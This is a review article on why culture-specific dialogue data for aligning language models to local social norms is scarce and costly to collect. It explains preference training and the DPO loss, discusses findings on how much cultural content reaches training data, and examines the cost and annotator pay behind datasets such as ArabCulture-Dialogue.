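# Culture-specific dialogue data for aligning language models to local social norms: scarcity, cost and alternatives

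## Social norms, preference training and the data they need

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text one word or word-piece at a time. Developers then train it further on example answers and on people's choices between answers. This phase, called post-training, shapes how the model greets, refuses, apologises and criticises, but most of the data used contains little information about how people in any particular place do those things. As a result, the model can give a fluent, courteous answer that a local reader would consider wrong.

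*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver in Iran who tells his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A passenger from elsewhere might thank him and get out. An Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people often do not mean what they literally say, and would insist on paying. To answer well, a model would need to have learned that this sentence is a ritual offer when a driver in Iran says it to a passenger, and that the passenger is expected to refuse.

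Being polite in general does not give a model that knowledge. The same researchers ran an automatic politeness classifier over the responses of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The classifier rated 84.5 percent of the responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent followed Iranian custom in scenes that call for taarof. Newer models may well score higher, but the gap still matters because a developer could easily mistake general politeness for knowledge of local norms.

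### Facts, values and norms

Research on culture in language models often merges cultural facts, values and social norms.

A cultural fact is information about a place or a people that someone can look up or learn from experience. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) give two examples in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*: a rotating tropical storm is called a hurricane off the United States and a typhoon off Korea, and tofu pudding in China is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north. A model that gets these wrong has made an ordinary error, which someone can correct with a reference book.

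A value is a general priority that a person or population holds, such as family over career. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values many researchers use, writes that values apply across actions and situations, while norms usually concern specific ones (Schwartz, 2022). Obedience and honesty, two examples of values in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, at school, in politics or among strangers.

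A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which others uphold by approving or disapproving. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), the rules differ for different members of the group, which matters for data collection.

Liu and colleagues remark that language processing researchers sometimes use "common sense" and "norms" interchangeably. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, list norms, morals, values and common sense together as parts of cultural knowledge. Grouping them does little harm in a literature survey but more in training data, because one value can call for different behavior in different situations. In one scene from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, a boss getting up for coffee offers some to an employee, who should at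 first decline. In another, an employee who has brought a traditional drink to a meeting offers it to the chief executive, who could seem disrespectful by declining. Respect is plausibly the value at stake in both scenes, so a dataset that recorded only that Iranians prize respect would give a model no basis for choosing between accepting and declining.

Some recent work keeps norms and values separate by design. *The Culture Within* (2026) used a language model to extract individual norms from country profiles and turn each one into a scenario with a question. The model then wrote two responses, one supported by the norm and one supported by a contradictory norm. It assigned values to the norm in a separate step, using a list of 19 that derives from Schwartz's work.

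### Why norms are hard to write down

Gohari Sadr and colleagues use six fields to describe each scene, covering the setting, the user's role, the model's role, the background, the opening remark and the expected response. Changing one of the other fields can reverse the expected response. A guest should normally turn down a first offer of food, but a guest who has already declined chocolate a couple of times should accept a piece if the host now insists. Moving the scene to another country can also change the rule. *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023), a collection of Chinese and American dialogues, records how a person of lower status should respond to a superior's compliment. The Chinese norm is to mention one's own shortcomings and promise to learn from one's seniors, while the American norm is to say thank you gracefully.

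People are also poor at listing the norms they hold. Children learn much about norms without deliberate teaching, and adults hardly notice how they apply them. People usually become aware of a norm when someone breaks it. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students act like lodgers in their parents' homes, polite and distant. Their families reacted with bewilderment, embarrassment and anger, and accused them of being selfish, nasty or impolite. Before the experiment, probably nobody in these families would have listed a norm against being too polite to one's parents.

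The taarof study roughly measures how much a written rule misses. The researchers took their expected responses from academic and cultural references, had five native speakers review them, and then asked 33 other people to respond to a sample of the scenes. Where taarof was called for, native Persian speakers matched the written expectation 81.8 percent of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60.0 percent and non-Iranians 42.3 percent. With only 11 people in each group, the exact figures are imprecise, but the order is what one would expect if people learn the norm by living with it. Some of the native speakers' departures from the written expectation may be careless answers, and others may reflect a practice that differs slightly from the written rule.

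Observing what people do does not fully solve the problem either. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) covers, people prefer to follow a norm if they believe both that others follow it and that others think one ought to. Behaviour alone does not reveal these beliefs. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the habit is not a social norm. A norm can also exist where people rarely follow it. An anthropologist found that starving hunters among the Ik people rarely shared their prey, but hunted alone to avoid having to share it, which the norm of sharing explains.

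A language model is not a member of the group whose norms it learns, so some of those norms don't apply to its own conversations. It may still need them when it advises someone, translates for them or writes on their behalf. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a test that uses health questions, researchers prompted a language model to extract norms from profiles of six cultures. Their prompt included a warning that many norms of human communication would not apply to an AI, and suggested dropping rules about respectful titles. Dropping those rules is reasonable when a patient types symptoms into a chatbot, but it would be a mistake when a model drafts the same patient's letter to a doctor.

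### From raw text to preferences

Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word-piece in a vast body of text. It can pick up norms at this stage, but mostly by accident, since people who share a norm seldom spell it out. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference training then uses comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

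The table applies each kind of record to the taxi ride.

| Stage | One record holds | In the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A stretch of text | A page of a novel in which a passenger and a driver argue over the fare |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and one good answer | The driver's offer, and a reply that insists on paying |
| Preference training | A prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response | The driver's offer, the reply that insists, and the reply that accepts with thanks |

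The fine-tuning record contains only the appropriate reply. The preference record also includes the mistake, but doesn't explain why one reply was preferred. Gohari Sadr and colleagues built their training set of 532 items by collecting labelled responses from five models, adding pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies written by GPT-4, and filtering the set by hand.

### The DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use comparisons, developers first train a separate reward model to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that how likely a person is to prefer one response over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the original model.

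Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the second step has a known best solution, in which the ideal model $\pi^*$ reweights the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the probabilities of two language models:

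$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such records, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
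- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it.
- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response: above 0 if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, below 0 if less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
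- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

When training begins, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios for the taxi record are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. If the log-ratio after some training is +2 for the preferred reply and −1 for the rejected one, the model gives the insisting reply about 7.4 times its original probability and the accepting reply about 0.37 times. With $\beta=0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.574$, the loss falls to about 0.554.

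That calculation depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, which is 3. Log-ratios of +5 and +2 also give 0.554, as do −1 and −4, where both replies have become less likely than before training. The loss does not measure whether a response is good in itself.

In preference training, a model learns nothing about a norm from a pair of replies that both follow it or both break it. Suppose both candidate replies accept the free ride and a native annotator, a paid person from the culture concerned, picks the warmer one. Training will make the model's thanks warmer. If both replies insist on paying and the annotator picks the shorter one, training will favour brevity. Neither choice contains any information about whether a passenger should insist.

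Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that if people are equally likely to prefer either response, the ideal DPO model keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities exactly as it was in the reference model. Developers commonly discard near-ties, and performance fell when these researchers added them to DPO training for translation and summarisation. Annotators can also split evenly when they hold firm opinions. If half come from places where a passenger should insist and half from places where thanks are enough, their judgements look like a tie although nobody was undecided.

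Even when a model often breaks a norm, only a minority of its response pairs may differ on it. Llama 3 met the expectation in 41.7 percent of the scenes that called for taarof. If a developer independently drew two replies per scene from such a model, at most about 49 percent of the pairs (2 × 0.417 × 0.583) would contain one reply that followed the norm and one that broke it. The share would be lower if the model tended to fail the same scenes. The choice of scenes matters too. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that rewards reflect human values only within the scenarios that designers or annotators provide, and often fail to generalise beyond them. A preference record therefore conveys a norm only if the norm applies in the prompt's situation, the two responses differ on it, and the person choosing between them knows the difference.

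The first question is why such data is scarce even though people talk so much. Li and colleagues name cost as one obstacle, and post-training data may also lose cultural content that the original web text had. The second question is whether information about norms comes from rankings of candidate responses or from conversations whose turns people have labelled with the norm that applies. The third is what can replace either kind of data. Researchers have tried answers to value surveys and dialogues written by language models, but it is uncertain whether either can contain a norm that nobody from the culture put there.

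## Why local conversation is scarce in training data

Little of what people say each day ends up in the text that developers use to train language models. In the largest count of cultural content in that text, *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere labelled over 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. They found cultural content in about 65 percent of a sample of web documents, but in only 12 percent of the prompts in a large fine-tuning dataset.

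Command A, one of Cohere's language models, did most of the labelling. It gave each sample a subject, a task, a country if the content depended on one, and a cultural label. The cultural labels cover knowledge of customs, attitudes and values, behaviour in a particular situation, stereotypes, and looser cultural references, such as a wedding budget in rupees.

| Dataset | Use | Samples labelled | Share with cultural content |
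|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Fine-tuning, written by volunteers in many countries | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training, with participants from many countries | 8,010 | 50.3% |
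| ShareLM | Users' real conversations with AI | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe cultural content as declining at every stage of training, with less in preference data than in fine-tuning data. The preference dataset, UltraFeedback, does contain fewer cultural samples because it is small, but they make up a larger share of it than of the fine-tuning dataset, Dolci.

### How far to trust the fall

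Three native speakers per language checked the labels on 100 Aya prompts in each of English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and both written forms of Chinese. They mostly agreed on the place labels but much less on the cultural label, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.24 and 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Command A's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Nobody checked the web documents like this, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 65 to 12 percent.

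A more serious problem is that Command A labeled whole documents from the pre-training data but only the prompts from the post-training data. A long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a local dish than a one-line question is. Command A's instructions create a bias in the other direction, because they treat any request to translate a book passage as cultural, whatever the passage is about. About 95 percent of translation samples received a cultural label, which inflates the figures for post-training data that contains many translation requests.

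Sahu and colleagues attribute much of the fall to subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the Dolci sample and 89 percent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 percent of CulturaX. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own rate of cultural content within each subject, its overall share of cultural content would rise only to about 26 percent. The remaining gap may be a real loss, or it may come from comparing documents with prompts.

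Most of the cultural content at every stage also consisted of facts or passing references. A model trained on a lot of it could learn about festivals and food without learning how to turn down an invitation.

### More languages and the same few countries

When researchers added languages to a dataset one at a time, the number of places it covered kept growing, but the share of cultural content levelled off. That share depended more on how people had collected the data. Aya's contributors wrote their own prompts, and two thirds of these had cultural content, whereas an English mathematics problem translated into Nepali contains nothing about Nepal.

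A few countries dominate the cultural content. India is the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci, and China and the United States are in the top ten of both. Only one African and one South American country appear in CulturaX's top 50. India's lead in CulturaX may partly reflect the sampling, since the researchers took 10,000 documents from each language other than English and India has many written languages.

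The same imbalance exists within languages. Among the Spanish samples with a cultural label and a location, 31.5 percent concern Spain and 13.5 percent Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. A model trained on this data would probably learn more about manners in Spain than in Mexico.

### Why everyday talk is missing from the start

Command A labelled only 668 of the 860,371 CulturaX documents as "conversation". This is an undercount, because it had to choose one subject per document and could label a chat about money as finance. But there are good reasons to expect a real shortage of conversation.

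Much everyday talk happens between family and friends at home, on the phone or in closed message groups, where web crawlers cannot collect it. Public forums contain conversation, but mostly between strangers who know that others are reading. People may refuse a stranger's request on a forum quite differently from an aunt's request at dinner.

Most local conversation is spoken, so someone has to record it with the speakers' consent and transcribe it. Even a careful transcript can miss the social norm. In many places a slow, hesitant "yes" is a polite refusal, but in a transcript it can look like agreement.

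Many dialects also have no standard spelling. If speakers write the same phrase in five ways, each version appears, on average, a fifth as often in the training data. Software that sorts web pages by language may also mislabel dialect text or discard it. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 AI users. One respondent described asking in Kajkavian, a regional variety spoken in Croatia, whether tram eleven was running, and never getting a usable answer. Questions in English about a Toronto subway line worked, even with the line's nicknames.

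Poor answers from AI tools can make the shortage worse. Cohere warns, plausibly, that people who get such answers use the tools less, which leaves developers with less data from their communities. In one survey, 89.5 percent of respondents whose main language was not English said they switched to another language, most often English, when using AI. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and research contacts, so its percentages don't represent users in general.

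Finally, people usually leave norms unspoken, even in the conversations that do reach the web. If a guest in Tehran refuses tea twice and accepts the third offer, Command A might well label the exchange as having no cultural content, because its instructions exclude text whose only cultural feature is its language. Cohere's percentages therefore measure how often texts mention culture openly, and could miss many conversations in which people follow a norm without mentioning it.

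### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Research on culture often assumes that models already have the knowledge and need only the right prompt to use it, but Sahu and colleagues argue that the gap begins in the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who built the preference dataset Community Alignment, hold in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that models have learned varied values but default to a few. When they asked models for four responses with diverse values instead of sampling four separately, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent. This shows that models can write from a traditional point of view, but it does not establish that they have learned local norms such as when a Brazilian host expects a guest to say no.

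Research on local facts also suggests that models have knowledge they don't use. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Most models scored over 10 percentage points higher on English questions that named the user's country than on questions where the local language was the only hint, and one scored 68 points higher in the Bengali test. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap. However, naming the country also made stories more alike and more stereotyped.

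*The Culture Within* measured how often three models followed documented cultural norms in free-form answers. They did so in 40 to 52 percent of answers when no country was named, 58 to 75 percent when the country was named, and 93 to 96 percent when the norm was stated as well. The models could therefore follow nearly all these norms when the prompt stated them, but naming the country was often not enough. Some of the failures with only the country named must come from not applying norms the models had learned, because the models chose the right option more often when given two to choose from. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, a public website that may have been in the models' pre-training data, so the results are a poor guide to unpublished norms.

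A low score in a local language can also reflect weak command of the language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages on questions that depend on local knowledge and questions that do not. They estimated a model's ability on each set, in English and in the local language, and calculated

$$\text{knowledge gap}=(\text{local}-\text{English})_{\text{cultural}}-(\text{local}-\text{English})_{\text{general}}$$

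For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones, a knowledge gap of +0.95. The models did worse in the local language on both sets, but by much less on cultural questions. The gap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations. Translation may account for some of the gap. The general questions were translated into the local language and the cultural ones into English, so each set may have favoured its original language. The questions were also mostly exam-style and tested facts more than manners.

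### Fluent but foreign

Models built for one region may still not reflect its values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. It placed each model's answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey, which asks large samples in many countries about their values, on a map of national averages. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from India on this map than the United States was. This is evidence against the view that models already have the local knowledge and need only the local language to bring it out.

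Opinion questions gave a similar result. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30 percent of Indians answered "very good" and 17 percent "very bad". Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad", compared with the 63 percent of Americans who chose it. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian, or asking in Hindi, changed their answers to opinion questions only slightly.

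The researchers also used NormAd, a test that asks whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. Sarvam-M answered 35 percent of the Indian items correctly, about the same as guessing, while the global model it was built on scored 61 percent. In one story a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. The global model labelled this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M labelled it acceptable. With only 29 Indian items, the size of the drop is uncertain.

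Agarwal and colleagues blame scarce local data. The developers of three of the Indian models machine-translated English instruction datasets, which can teach a model to write an American email in Hindi. But the researchers didn't train a model on a large body of original Indian text, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. Scarcity also can't fully explain Sarvam-M's result, because the original model did better before it was fine-tuned on Indian data. Most of the models were small, and the strongest was GPT-4o, so the findings may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

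### What post-training does to existing knowledge

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) describe one way a model could become unable to use something it knew. They fine-tuned three models towards one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left their default choice mostly unchanged. This suggests that the knowledge had survived, although the recognition training may have retaught some of it.

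Other evidence is mixed. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports signs that safety training both blocks and removes cultural knowledge. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Mistral follow cultural norms more but Llama more likely to put personal preferences first. The effect seems to depend on the model and its training data.

Cohere's fine-tuning experiment also gives some support to the idea that models have knowledge they don't use, despite the study's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on Dolci with some of the prompts translated into 66 languages. They trained a second version on the same samples with the labels for culture, country, subject and task attached, leaving out some labels at random. This version learned to write such labels before its answer and scored 73.4 percent on NormAd, compared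 with 65.4 percent for the version without labels.

That is a gain of 8 percentage points, or about 12 percent of the lower score. Cohere's blog post *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports it as "+8%". The figure comes from a single run in which the models answered directly. When they reasoned step by step first, the labels lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7 percent. The labels also lowered the score on everyday cultural facts by 1 point.

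The labels added no new descriptions of how people behave anywhere, so any gain must come mainly from better use of what the model had already seen. Further training on only the 474,800 samples with cultural labels raised the NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 5. The NormAd gain is disappointing, but it is not surprising if most of the samples contained facts and translation requests.

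There is therefore a fairly strong case that models have unused knowledge of broad values, local facts and published norms, but a much weaker case that they have it of unwritten norms. A model could infer an unwritten norm from many examples of people following it, but most of those examples are in private, spoken conversations that web crawls do not reach.

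## What it costs to collect dialogue in one culture

If the conversations that show a norm are missing from the web, a developer has to pay people to write them. The clearest published price is for ArabCulture-Dialogue, a dataset of short everyday conversations set in 13 Arabic-speaking countries. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* that the dataset cost about $10,000 to make. It contains 3,471 dialogues in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, each paired with a version in the relevant country's dialect, so each pair cost about $2.88.

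Each dialogue has about six turns and 50 words, with three candidate replies, only one of which fits local custom. The dialogues cover 54 subtopics of daily life, within broader topics such as food, weddings, death and parenting.

### From recruitment to a finished dialogue

The researchers hired two native speakers for each country, 26 people in all. Every annotator had to speak standard Arabic and the local dialect fluently, know local customs well, have finished high school and have lived in the country for more than ten years. The residence requirement makes recruitment harder, but it excludes people who learned the language from their parents and know the customs only from visits.

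Recruits sometimes need to speak the right dialect as well as the right language. In *NusaX*, an early account of such recruitment, Winata, Aji and colleagues (2022) needed people to translate 1,000 online comments and reviews into each of ten local languages of Indonesia. They note that finding competent speakers generally means working with local language communities, and that most of these languages have several dialects, whose words and meanings can differ a lot. So they had each candidate translate three samples, then asked the other translators for that language whether they could understand the result. This cheap test catches dialect mismatches that a question about someone's native language would miss.

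Projects then train their annotators and writers. Al Kautsar and colleagues held workshops, wrote a detailed guideline and reviewed a set of trial annotations from each person before the main work began. Winata and colleagues gave two hours of training on their annotation software. SocialDial, a dataset of Chinese dialogues, trained students as writers.

Al Kautsar and colleagues started the writing with a model-generated draft in standard Arabic. (They name the drafting model as GPT-4o in their text but GPT-5 in their diagram.) The annotators, who were not allowed to use language models, corrected the language, flow and customs. They also had to fix two recurring faults. Some dialogues gave away the right reply, and in others its tone or structure made it stand out from the wrong ones.

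The same annotators then put each dialogue into their dialect, with instructions to write what people would say instead of translating word for word. The other annotator for the country checked the result. A check of 50 random dialogues per country followed, and annotators revised whatever failed. Even so, the right reply was sometimes noticeably longer than the wrong ones or opened with a telltale phrase, so the annotators went back over all three replies in both varieties, 20,826 replies in total. A final check of 60 dialogues per country found only one or two minor problems for each country.

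For NusaX, translators corrected each other's work, and the researchers examined 100 corrected sentences in each of the three languages they spoke themselves. In each language, 61 to 67 of the 100 involved swapping or adjusting a word, and at most 3 involved a major change. In Sundanese, 55 of the 100 replaced Indonesian words that the translator had left in. Sundanese speakers regularly mix the two languages, so some of these corrections may have produced purer Sundanese than people speak. This hardly matters for a translation dataset, but in a dialogue meant to show how people talk to a neighbour, such corrections may remove the everyday speech the developer paid to collect.

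### What the $10,000 leaves out

Al Kautsar and colleagues based their dialogues on ArabCulture, an earlier benchmark of 3,482 questions written by people, each with a situation, a continuation that fits local custom and two that don't. The total therefore excludes the cost of what is probably the hardest part of the work, noticing that a custom exists and inventing a plausible mistake. The drafting model also saved annotators from writing the dialogues from scratch. The total may also leave out the researchers' own time for writing guidelines and checking samples.

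Machine drafts can also make dialogue less natural in ways that annotators miss. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that workers who check a model's output are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the harder work of disagreeing with it. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, people had supplied the customs, so the model had little chance to get those wrong, but it wrote the talk around them, such as how the speakers greet each other, how soon they come to the point and how they soften a request. An annotator could easily leave slightly foreign versions of these in place because they aren't incorrect. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the style of the standard Arabic text still shows in some of the dialect versions.

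The price of $2.88 per pair also depends on what annotators earn. If all the steps for a pair took half an hour, the annotators earned at most $5.76 an hour. At $20 an hour, the same work would have cost about $35,000.

### Which models still need such data

Al Kautsar and colleagues gave models a dialogue and asked which of the three replies was most appropriate. The table shows how often some of the models chose correctly when the prompt did not name the country.

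| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA 9B (made for Arabic) | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Hala 9B (made for Arabic) | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The two large proprietary models recognised nearly all of these customs, in both dialect and standard Arabic, so more data of the same kind would probably improve them little. The small open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, have much more room to improve. Naming the country and region raised Hala's score in dialect to only 76.3 percent, which suggests that most of its errors come from missing knowledge. These small models matter because an organisation can run them cheaply on its own machines.

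The highest and lowest scores in the table both need some caution. A GPT model drafted the dialogues, which may have made them easier for GPT-5, and the earlier benchmark was public, so it may have been in the larger models' training data. The researchers scored answers by the probability a model gave to each option, so a small model that handles this format badly would score close to a third whatever it had learned.

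Models also find it easier to choose a reply than to write one. When the researchers asked models to continue a dialogue in a given country's dialect, an automatic language identifier assigned only 45 percent of GPT-5's replies and 51 percent of Gemini's to that dialect. The identifier is imperfect (it recognised only 72 to 76 percent of the same models' standard Arabic as standard Arabic), and neighbouring dialects overlap, but the models could clearly improve. Fine-tuning raised the figure for Llama from 6 to 13 percent and for Gemma from 16 to 17 percent. A dataset of about 270 dialogues per country can test whether a model knows a dialect, but it seems too small to teach one.

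GPT-5, used as a judge, rated its own translations into dialect 4.5 out of 5 on average and the human translations 3.9. The human versions may really have been stiffer, since they were translations too. But the gap may not mean that human dialect writers are no longer needed, because GPT-5 was rating its own output, and a model that produces slightly bookish Yemeni would also rate slightly bookish Yemeni higher. The researchers compared a sample of its meaning and fluency ratings with human ratings and found adequate agreement, with some variation that they did not consider negligible.

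### How the cost multiplies

ArabCulture-Dialogue has about five pairs for each of the 702 combinations of its 13 countries and 54 subtopics. It does not systematically vary who is talking to whom, although many norms depend on this. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) combines six situations, such as offering food or giving criticism, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or grandparent and grandchild. Its Indian annotators favoured more open gratitude at work than within the family. A dataset that recorded only "India, asking a favour" would average these two preferences.

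Suppose a developer wanted the Arabic dataset to cover five relationships, with two dialogues for each, one where the speaker follows the norm and one where the speaker breaks it.

$$13\times54\times5\times2=7{,}020\ \text{cells}$$

At five pairs per cell, the design needs 35,100 pairs, which would cost about $101,000 at $2.88 each. Two modest additions to the design have raised the cost tenfold. Splitting each country into two regions or two age groups would double it.

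The estimate assumes that every additional pair costs the same as the first ones, which is unlikely. Some would be cheaper because the guideline and the workshops already exist, and an annotator can turn a conversation between friends into one between colleagues faster than they can write a new one. Some cells would be empty, because a subtopic such as children's games has little to do with a boss and an employee.

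Other pairs would cost more. The earlier benchmark supplied only one right continuation per situation, so someone would have to work out the norm for each of five relationships. In some languages, a change of relationship also affects nearly every sentence. Javanese speech levels, for example, depend on status, age, kinship and familiarity, according to Winata and colleagues, so a writer who replaces a friend with a father-in-law may have to rewrite the whole conversation. And 26 annotators would each have to produce about 1,350 pairs instead of 134. Either they would work ten times as long, probably with less care towards the end, or the developer would have to find more people who meet the same requirements.

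Some cells are also probably not worth filling. Only 1,390 of the 3,471 dialogues are labeled as showing a custom specific to the country. In Yemen the share is 206 of 273, but in Jordan it is 17 of 290. Dividing the cost evenly gives about $4 per country-specific dialogue in Yemen and $49 in Jordan. The other Jordanian dialogues are still useful for a model that knows no Arab customs, since it needs the shared ones too, but a developer does not need to pay for those 13 times. A developer could save a lot by first asking native speakers which customs differ from those in neighboring countries.

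### What annotators earn

Published pay rates vary so widely that the choice of rate can affect such an estimate more than any other item. Zhang and colleagues paid the annotators of Community Alignment by the hour, at rates that depended on education and country. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, hired people in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label whether YouTube comments refer to gender and with what attitude. Although these workers labelled comments and did not write dialogue, *GENDIS* is one of the few projects to publish what it paid in each country.

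| Project | Work | Published pay or total | Works out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture-Dialogue (Al Kautsar and colleagues) | Revising, putting into dialect and checking 3,471 dialogues | About $10,000 in total | $2.88 per pair |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Choosing among four responses in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | $28–90 an hour | $28–90 an hour |
| Culturally-Aware Conversations (Havaldar and colleagues) | Choosing among five replies in 48 conversations | $20 an hour, 42 minutes on average | $14 per person, $0.29 per choice |
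| GENDIS, India (Koch and colleagues) | Labelling 3,200 comments per person | About $4.40 a day | $0.55 an hour |
| GENDIS, Nigeria | The same | About $8.60 a day | $1.08 an hour |
| GENDIS, Kenya | The same | About $10.47–13.92 a day | $1.31–1.74 an hour |

The hourly figures for GENDIS assume a paid day of eight hours. The contrast within India is clear without that assumption, since an annotator there earns more from one hour at the lowest Community Alignment rate than from six days at the GENDIS rate. Koch and colleagues followed their institution's rates for short-term consultants in each country. Local prices explain part of the gap between countries, but they cannot explain a gap this large within one country, so an Indian annotator's pay seems to depend largely on who is hiring.

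The totals are also hard to compare because the annotation tasks required different amounts of thought. The GENDIS annotators each went through 3,200 comments in about 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds, while Havaldar and colleagues' annotators took a little under a minute per conversation. Neither group had to write anything. For Havaldar and colleagues' dataset, OpenAI's o3 model wrote the conversations, the researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30, and four professors advised on the design over many months. The 16 paid annotators cost about $224 in total, surely a small part of what the dataset cost to make.

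### Finding people in the right place

A larger budget does not help when a recruitment platform has too few people in a country. Havaldar and colleagues recruited most of their annotators on Prolific, a website where people take paid studies, and say they chose their eight countries because Prolific has many users there. The paper on PLURAL, a preference dataset made from value surveys, reports a shortage of evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Such shortages are probably most common in the countries with the least data, so developers who rely on these platforms will tend to collect more data from places that already have some.

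Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* that few platforms let researchers select workers by nationality. Through Toloka, which does let researchers filter by country, they recruited 100 respondents in 16 countries. Of these, 36 were in Venezuela and 24 in Brazil, leaving an average of about three in each of the other countries. A researcher could still have recruited two native annotators in many of these countries, but not a panel balanced by age, region and class.

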